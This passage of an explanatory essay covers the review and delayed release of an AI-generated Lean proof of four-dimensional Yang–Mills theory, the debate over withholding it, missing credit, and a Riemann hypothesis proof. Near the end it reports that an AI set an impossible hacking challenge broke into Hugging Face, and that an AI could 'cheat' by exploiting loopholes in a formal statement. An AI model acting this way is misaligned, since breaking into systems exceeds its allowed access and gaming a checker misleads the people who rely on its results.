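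OpenAI had also asked the shepherds to help turn raw data into scientific understanding, and incomplete understanding is a bigger problem for that purpose. By mid-November, people knew that the theory exists but could not properly explain why. Douglas and colleagues planned meetings to work on this, first with an enlarged group and eventually with the wider community.

### The missing credit

Reporting on the attribution check, Douglas and colleagues write that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited", but they do not name that work there.

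Bałaban is the obvious candidate, given how closely OpenAI's approach follows Bałaban's. Bałaban's programme spans a long series of papers from the 1980s, so a text could easily mention the name once without showing which steps came from which paper. Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor also worked on the problem, and in 1993 they published a construction of four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory in a limited region, using a different way of cutting off short distances. Someone who has read Bałaban's papers, the 1993 paper and OpenAI's proof would have to judge whether the proof owes anything to the 1993 work.

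The committee is less likely to have meant Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on Yang–Mills theory with AI tools. 4 gravitons reports that OpenAI's rough timeline puts its result before the pair posted their unfinished work online. Alpöge is the Anthropic mathematician from the Navier–Stokes dispute, so OpenAI had good reason to be careful about credit this time.

The committee was well qualified to make this finding but not entirely detached. Jaffe had been Bałaban's co-author, so a reader could suspect him of wanting that line of work to get the recognition it deserved. There is little reason to think this swayed the result. Jaffe's familiarity with the papers makes the finding credible, and four other people signed the statement.

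OpenAI could have avoided the problem, since AGMAI had given its advice on searching the literature and crediting earlier ideas almost four weeks before the announcement. Holding the proof back gave the reviewers time to notice the missing credit but did not fix it. The committee was still describing the fault in the present tense on 25 November, a month after the announcement, and somebody still has to rewrite the text.

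### One theory accepted

The committee accepted that OpenAI's model had constructed pure quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. However, Antipov reports that the proof does not show that the infinite-volume limit is unique.

The averages in a finite box depend on its size and on what happens at its edges. A proof may show that an average stays within fixed bounds as the box grows without showing that it approaches a single value. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... stays within bounds but keeps alternating. Picking out only the zeros or only the ones gives a steady sequence, but the two choices give different answers. Mathematicians often construct infinite systems by picking out a sequence of boxes whose averages do approach a single value, and a different sequence might lead to a different theory.

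This happens in physics. A very large cold magnet can be magnetised in either of two opposite directions, depending on conditions at its surface. Physicists expect pure Yang–Mills theory to have only one outcome, but a proof of existence does not need to show that, because one theory is enough for the prize problem.

OpenAI's proof does not address the prize problem's other requirement, a mass gap, which means that the lightest particle has a mass above zero. Electromagnetism has no gap because photons have no mass. Gluons also have no mass in the equations, but in simulations of the pure theory they bind into particles called glueballs, the lightest of which has nearly twice the mass of a proton.

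A proof of existence is only a small step towards proving the gap. Bałaban's method works at short distances, where the force is weak, but the gap depends on what happens at long distances. If the lightest particle has mass *m*, correlations between points a distance *r* apart fade roughly like e^(−*mr*) in suitable units. Proving this requires controlling the theory where the force is strong and the usual approximations fail. "Half of a Millennium Prize problem" fairly describes what the prize asks for, but it does not mean that the remaining half is equally hard.

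### The theories with matter

The committee had not assessed OpenAI's claims about quantum chromodynamics or the Standard Model when it published its verdict on pure Yang–Mills theory. Its members could not simply extend the verdict to those claims, because adding matter creates new ways for a formal theorem to fail to express what was intended.

Quantum chromodynamics has six types of quark with different masses. Asymptotic freedom survives with up to 16 types, so a theorem could cover a version with one type, or with massless quarks, and be mistaken for a theorem about the full theory. The simplest way of putting a particle like a quark on a four-dimensional grid produces 16 copies of it, so a reviewer also has to check that the 15 unwanted copies are gone in the limit. Physicists have good methods for removing them in quantum chromodynamics, but the problem is much worse in theories that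 treat left-handed and right-handed particles differently, as the Standard Model does.

The claim about a "completion of the Standard Model", which needs the most careful reading, concerns a grand unified theory based on the group SU(5). For that theory to describe our world, something has to split the single force back into three and give the particles their masses. In the usual version, Higgs fields do both. A critic quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) looked through the material on 25 November and objected that OpenAI's construction has no Higgs field and therefore does neither.

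The critic's conclusion that OpenAI's SU(5) theory has nothing to do with the Standard Model goes a little too far, because the theory contains the Standard Model's force fields and matter particles. But if the Higgs field is missing, calling the theory a "completion" is misleading, even if the Lean proof is sound. OpenAI had used that description publicly since 26 October, and the committee had not yet reported on whether the theorem supports it.

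## The dispute over withholding and the release of 25 November

For 30 days after the announcement, nobody outside OpenAI and the committee could check whether the "completion of the Standard Model" really completed it. Physicists and mathematicians complained about this, mostly on blogs. In their fourth statement, Douglas and colleagues acknowledged "a good deal of controversy" and released everything they were still withholding. They also argued that a short check before release is a good idea.

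### Who complained and who shrugged

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and blogs about physics, was probably the most persistent critic. In mid-November he complained that the shepherds were still keeping the proofs secret for their own use. He hadn't liked OpenAI's more open releases either. In *AI and Chiral Fermions* (Woit 2026) and the posts around it, he calls the 722 papers of 6 October a "slopocalypse" and complains that nobody had bothered to put them in a useful order. The two complaints are compatible because Woit wants AI labs to follow the standards of experimental science, which means publishing how they got a result as well as the proof: which agents they used, trained on what data, with which prompts, and when.

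AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, objected too. Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons, reported on 6 November that the group wanted the physics result released immediately, so that everyone would have a fair chance to understand and use it. This put Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the official Yang–Mills prize problem, on opposite sides, at least formally. Jaffe sat on the committee that was withholding the proof, and Witten is one of AGMAI's nine members.

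Von Hippel himself was torn. He saw some logic in waiting, because OpenAI's earlier papers had been so badly written and because only physicists could say whether the theorem was really about Yang–Mills theory. But he found it "hard to argue against more transparency". His suggestion, which he called goofy, was to keep the paper back and release the Lean version. Four days later the committee did just that. (Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had paid von Hippel earlier in the autumn for his time on a post for its science blog. He says it did not interfere with what he wrote.)

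Many physicists cared less. Von Hippel had seen that some of them were indifferent to the result because nobody doubted that Yang–Mills theory works. Steed (2026), in 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, reports that physicists regard the proof as firmer support for something they already assumed. The theorists whom Kagan-Kans interviewed for an article of 17 November were more concerned about problems such as a flood of new papers and how to train students when AI does the calculations. For mathematicians, though, the proof itself is what matters, which may be why the pressure on the committee came mainly from them.

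### Delay

The simplest reply to the complaint about delay is that nobody needed the existence proof urgently. Physicists had used the theory for fifty years without one, and a journal would have taken far longer than a month to review 1,147 pages.

This works fairly well for the pure theory, where the public waited 15 days for the Lean proof and the committee produced a result in that time. It works badly for the material on quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model, which the committee kept for all 30 days and then released without an assessment. Readers waited a month for the files and a list of known problems. They also didn't know in advance how long the wait would be, because the committee never set a deadline.

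A month also matters more than it used to. Von Hippel notes that "math is no longer slow", and outsiders had simplified the ETH proof within two days of getting it.

Anthropic handled a smaller physics result differently. In August von Hippel had challenged AI companies to solve a big open problem in his old field, and Anthropic set Claude to work on a very long calculation in a simplified relative of Yang–Mills theory. The computing cost one to two thousand dollars. On 1 September, as Woit recounts, Anthropic sent the answer to Lance Dixon, a physicist who had ways of testing it, and announced the result only later. Von Hippel worried that Dixon might resent the surprise. The wait was unlikely to annoy anyone else, because nobody else knew a result was coming.

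OpenAI reversed this order by announcing the result before a committee checked it, so while the committee worked, people knew about a proof they could not read.

### Unequal access

Von Hippel reports that AGMAI's argument was about fairness as much as speed, because five physicists could study a new method that their colleagues could only guess at.

AI increases the advantage of a fifteen-day head start. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that his AI agents are "pretty much running 24 hours a day". Someone with early access to the Lean files could have immediately put similar agents to work on the next problem.

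The Lean files are especially useful for this. Von Hippel explains that AI got good at mathematics partly because a model in training can use Lean to check its answers without waiting for a person to grade them. Once someone has written a piece of physics in Lean, a model can train on that too. He names the mass gap, the other half of the prize problem, as the obvious first target. OpenAI had the Lean version 25 days before its competitors did, a longer head start than the committee had.

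The committee did not directly answer this objection in its statement. In its defence, the five members were busy checking the results, and there is no sign that any of them used the time to get ahead on their own research. But critics did not have to show that anyone had abused the arrangement, because other researchers could only trust that no one had.

### Power over other people's research

AGMAI can only advise AI companies, but the Yang–Mills committee decided when other physicists could see the proof. Pearl's joke about the warlord and his water therefore fitted this result better than the other two results.

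The five members replied that they would apply the same policy to anyone. This answers a charge of favouritism towards OpenAI, but it does not show that they had the right to set the policy. Nobody had elected the committee or asked physicists whether they wanted one. OpenAI had chosen the chair, who then chose the other members.

In its statement, the committee accepted only the objection that the group applying a policy of delay should not also set that policy. It did not concede that the delay was too long or the access unfair.

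### Publicity for a claim nobody could inspect

On 11 November, a day after the committee published its assessment of the pure theory, Woit called the Yang–Mills announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI had advertised quantum chromodynamics and a completion of the Standard Model but had released neither to the public.

In early October Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist on a one-year visit to OpenAI, posted a 123-page preprint on the difficulty of putting the Standard Model's left-handed and right-handed particles on a grid. He wrote it under his own name with heavy use of GPT-6 Astra, explained how he and Astra had divided the work, and went through several rounds with outside experts before posting it. Woit could therefore read the preprint and judge it. He thought it made a modest advance but was still a long way from a full definition of the theory in continuous space. By contrast, when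 OpenAI announced a far larger result about theories of the same kind three weeks later, no text was available to read.

OpenAI can fairly reply that the announcement told other researchers the problem was no longer open, and that its main claim held up, since the committee accepted the pure theory. The Standard Model claim has fared worse. When the files came out, the critic quoted by theHigherGeometer said he was "more convinced than ever" that "publicity stunt" was accurate, and called OpenAI's description of the Standard Model material "simply fraudulent". The critic is probably Woit, who had used the phrase "publicity stunt" two weeks earlier. "Fraudulent" is too strong, because it implies that OpenAI knew the description was wrong, and the quoted passage offers no evidence of that.

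Of the objections, the committee could do least about publicity, because OpenAI wrote the announcement. But the hold made the problem worse, because for a month anyone who wanted to dispute the company's wording had only the announcement to work from.

### Lost priority

Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge had put their unfinished work on Yang–Mills theory online, where anyone could see how far they had got. The only public evidence for OpenAI's claim to have been first was the rough timeline that 4 gravitons mentions.

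OpenAI may well have been first, but nobody outside could compare the two efforts while the files were secret. Anyone close to a proof also had to choose between finishing it, knowing that OpenAI would probably get the credit for being first, and dropping it without being able to learn from OpenAI's proof.

The committee's offer to look at other people's work was generous, but it didn't solve this problem, because a rival who accepted would be sending a manuscript to five people who had already read OpenAI's. The committee did point out that these authors could publish whenever they liked, and posting a paper publicly establishes a date better than sending it to a committee.

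OpenAI could have settled the dates on the first day, without revealing the proof, by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters computed from the file. Anyone who got the file later could recompute the string and confirm that the contents had not changed. Publishing the hash in September would have shown exactly what OpenAI had and when. It would not have helped Sussman and Alpöge finish, but they would have known that OpenAI already had a proof. Woit's proposal that labs publish their prompts and dates would also help settle the dates, though only after release.

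### The case for checking first

The committee had reason to worry about overstated claims. On 25 November, the day of its fourth statement, a physicist posted a paper on the preprint server arXiv that claimed a quantum theory of gravity and thanked GPT-6 Astra for its help. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both shared it. Oppenheim (2026) writes in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper "predictably blew up the internet", but thinks it does not come close to establishing such a theory.

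The paper starts from Einstein's theory and turns its variables into quantum ones. The original version of that programme stalled in the 1980s. Oppenheim looked for the problems that had stalled it and found that the paper sidesteps a few and assumes away or omits the rest. He works on a competing approach to gravity, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his criticism is specific and other physicists can check it.

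A claim about Yang–Mills theory would have spread at least as fast, and a Lean certificate would have made it more persuasive to people who don't know the certificate's limits. Von Hippel gives another reason for suspicion, writing that pushing an AI system to solve a problem beyond its abilities makes it more likely to "cheat". His example is an AI that broke into the website Hugging Face after somebody set it an impossible hacking challenge. In mathematics, an AI could cheat by finding a loophole in the formal statement, which the kernel would not catch.

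The committee's worry about unsolicited proofs was also reasonable. After his post for Anthropic, von Hippel heard from readers who said they had made breakthroughs with AI that journals and arXiv would not accept. He told them fairly bluntly that sending their work to the wrong person was a sign that it was incorrect.

The need to credit earlier work is probably the best argument for caution. Researchers were citing OpenAI's ETH paper in new work within days. If a widely read proof omits its sources, the papers that build on it are likely to omit them too, and few people go back to correct a reference list. An erratum in December would do little to restore credit to Bałaban if researchers had already learned the method from OpenAI in October.

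### Would readers have found the same faults?

Nobody can know what would have happened if the physics files had been public in October, but readers did get several other sets of files that autumn and quickly found faults in them.

On 6 October, the day of the mass release, Woit noticed people on X pointing out that some proofs were wrong. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) cites a Retraction Watch report that OpenAI made its withdrawals and repairs within a day.

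| Material | Fault | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 722 papers of 6 October | Errors that led to three withdrawals | Readers, at least in part | Within a day of release |
| ETH proof | Lean bound weaker than the paper's | Szeider | The day after release |
| Pure Yang–Mills theory | Formal theorem slightly too weak, earlier work not credited | The committee | While it was withholding material |
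| Standard Model material | No Higgs field | The critic quoted by theHigherGeometer | On the day of release |

The committee released the files with notes on the problems it already knew of, so the critic in the last row may have learned of the missing Higgs field from those notes. Even so, the criticism became public on the same day as the files. In the month before that, no one who had seen the proof had challenged OpenAI's description.

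So readers would probably have spotted the weak theorem within days. Sussman and Alpöge, for example, had been thinking about the same problem and had good reason to read OpenAI's statement closely. Readers also had good tools. Kagan-Kans reports that Astra's final score on the physics test built by Suvrat Raju and a colleague was 49 out of 50, after it showed that several of the official answers were wrong. Each correct answer cost less than $3. Karch, who had written one of the faulty answers, now runs one of his old papers through Astra every day, using a free subscription from OpenAI. Astra almost always finds something to comment on. A first reading has therefore become cheap, though none of this shows that Astra can judge a definition.

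If the weak theorem had been released, somebody would probably have posted that OpenAI had not proved what it said, and newspapers would have reported it. Somebody else would then have had to write stronger tests and show that the construction passes them, which takes longer and gets less attention. The committee found the weakness and dealt with it before the public heard about it. This avoided a fortnight of confusion and was the most useful result of the hold.

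I doubt that volunteers would have assigned credit as well. In the first weeks, readers of the ETH files produced shorter proofs and new corollaries, but no thorough audit of who deserved credit for what. The Yang–Mills committee finished at least a first audit within a month.

But the committee could have done all of this without secrecy. It could have put the files on GitHub on 26 October with a warning that nobody had assessed them, then checked them at the same pace and published the same findings on 10 November. Anyone worried about false claims could have pointed to the warning. This would have been better than the hold, which kept back the evidence for claims OpenAI had already made public. The argument for waiting a fortnight would have been much stronger if OpenAI had said nothing until the check was complete.

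### What the statement of 25 November says

Douglas and colleagues did not apologise, but wrote that there were good arguments on both sides and that somebody had to make a judgement call. Their experience with the first submission had persuaded them that checking before release is valuable, and they cited the weak theorem and the missing credit as evidence.

They concluded from this that a group like theirs should hold material for "a short, fixed period" and release it with an account of what it does and does not establish. This is a better policy than the one they had followed, which had no fixed end. The statement does not specify how long the period should be. A two-week limit, for example, would have expired on 9 November, a day before the committee released the Lean proof of the pure theory. The remaining material would also have come out that day, 16 days earlier than it did.

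It supports the idea with a comparison to arXiv, which holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them. The committee adds that its own questions are harder than the moderators' and need more time.

The comparison is only partly convincing. An arXiv moderator mainly checks whether a submission is proper research in the right category, not whether the theorem is true. This takes only days because it is easy to judge, and it lets through papers like the one on quantum gravity. An author tired of waiting can also post the paper on a personal website, whereas people who wanted OpenAI's proof couldn't get it anywhere else. And arXiv doesn't put out a press release about a paper before moderators have seen it. The statement doesn't cover announcements, although the announcement turned an ordinary review into a public wait. A fixed hold would work much better if it covered the company's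 publicity as well as the files.

In the second half of the statement, however, the committee wrote that a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it". It said physicists should decide on one through an open discussion, preferably under a professional society. That discussion had not yet happened, and until it did, the committee promised, "we will not delay release".

Someone can consistently support a hold and refuse to impose one, just as a judge may think a law would be sensible and still decline to invent it. One could object that immediate release is also a policy, chosen by the same five people, and that withholding is safer when in doubt because publication can't be undone. But a hold burdens people who never agreed to it, while the people who impose it already have the files. If the committee had to guess what physicists would want, it was safer to guess that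 they would want to see the proof.

Mathematicians had already discussed a similar case. The survey behind the AGMAI recommendations included a case in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details, which is close to what happened in physics a month later. More than 600 people replied, so mathematicians were consulted far more than physicists were. AGMAI says "a clear plurality" supported its recommendations, which may be less than a majority. A physics society could easily use the same method.

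The committee then released all the remaining OpenAI material it held, as received. It marked each item as unassessed, noted the problems it knew of, and said that the release was not an endorsement. Its own assessments would follow when they were ready, and it promised to release any further material from OpenAI when it arrived.

That promise binds only the committee. OpenAI had withheld the written proof of the pure theory for 47 days before announcing it, longer than the committee withheld anything after the announcement. The statement does not prevent the company from doing so again, so critics concerned mainly about delay should probably direct their objections to OpenAI.

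### Reactions to the release

The release ended the complaint about secrecy, and attention moved to the files' contents. Woit said the committee was defending its earlier decision while giving in to the controversy, which is a fair summary of the statement.

The labels also caused some confusion. *Un théorème « un peu trop faible » au départ* (Lausson 2026), published on 7 December, has a headline saying that OpenAI "believes" it has proved Yang–Mills but that the physicists are publishing everything marked "not assessed". The committee had already assessed and accepted the proof for the pure theory, and the label applied to the rest, but someone who read only the headline would think the whole result was in doubt. The theorem in the headline was too weak only at first, and the construction behind it had passed the stronger tests.

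Although a careful account was published with the files, a headline was still unclear about what the committee had accepted. That weakens the argument for withholding material until such an account is ready. A small table listing each theorem and its status might have helped journalists more than two pages of prose.

The headline also suggests that the committee had not published its assessments of quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model by 7 December. The Standard Model assessment matters more, because the committee would have to judge whether "completion" reasonably describes a theory that may lack a Higgs field.

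### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, five days before the committee's statement, another famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the hypothesis every other zero is a complex number with real part 1/2.

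According to Steed, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the result, and a computer has checked the roughly 17 million lines of code in the proof. In that account, one of the people who produced the result was the first to see it, and no panel of outside experts decided when others could. The "shepherd" process was OpenAI's experiment, and Anthropic had no obligation to copy it.

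It also had much less need to. Here is the Riemann hypothesis as it appears in Mathlib, Lean's shared library:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

This covers every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero. The next condition leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the one after that leaves out 1, where the function is undefined but Lean still assigns it a value. The last line is the conclusion, that the real part of *s* is 1/2. People wrote this definition years before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. If the 17 million lines end in a proof of this statement, a number theorist can finish the statement check quickly.

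Nothing comparable existed for Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to decide what a formal version of the theory should contain before it could say whether OpenAI's theorem matched it. This is a good reason for experts to spend two weeks on one proof and two minutes on another, and it suggests that holding every result for the same length of time would be a mistake.

People still need to explain the Riemann proof and trace its sources. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need about 197 days to get through the code, so withholding it until somebody had read it would have been pointless. Whoever explains the proof will have to work from a shorter account.
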